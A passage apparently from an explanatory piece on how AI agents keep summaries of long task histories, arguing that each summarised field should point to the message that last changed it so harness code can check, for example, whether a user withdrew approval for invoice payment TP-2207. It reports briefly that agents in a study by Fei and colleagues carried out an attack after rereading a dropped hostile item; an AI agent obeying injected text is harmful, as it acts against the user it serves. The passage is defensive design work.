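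Stored originals help most when the agent can identify the detail it needs, such as the exact wording of an error message or a figure from an invoice. They help little when the summary omits a rule or contains an outdated value, because nothing in the summary looks incomplete. An agent that reads "the user approved the amount" has no reason to search the old messages to see whether the user later withdrew that approval.

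Searching the whole history also brings back everything else in it, including old values and injected text. Fei and colleagues saw agents carry out an attack after rereading a hostile item that the summary had dropped. It is safer for each field to point to the message or action that last changed it, so that the harness can retrieve only that item.

The lookup is most reliable when ordinary code performs it at a fixed point. On 12 December, just before the payment, the harness would check its own records for the user's latest decision on TP-2207. It would find that the user had withdrawn approval on 10 December and cancel the payment, even if the agent's summary still described the invoice as approved.
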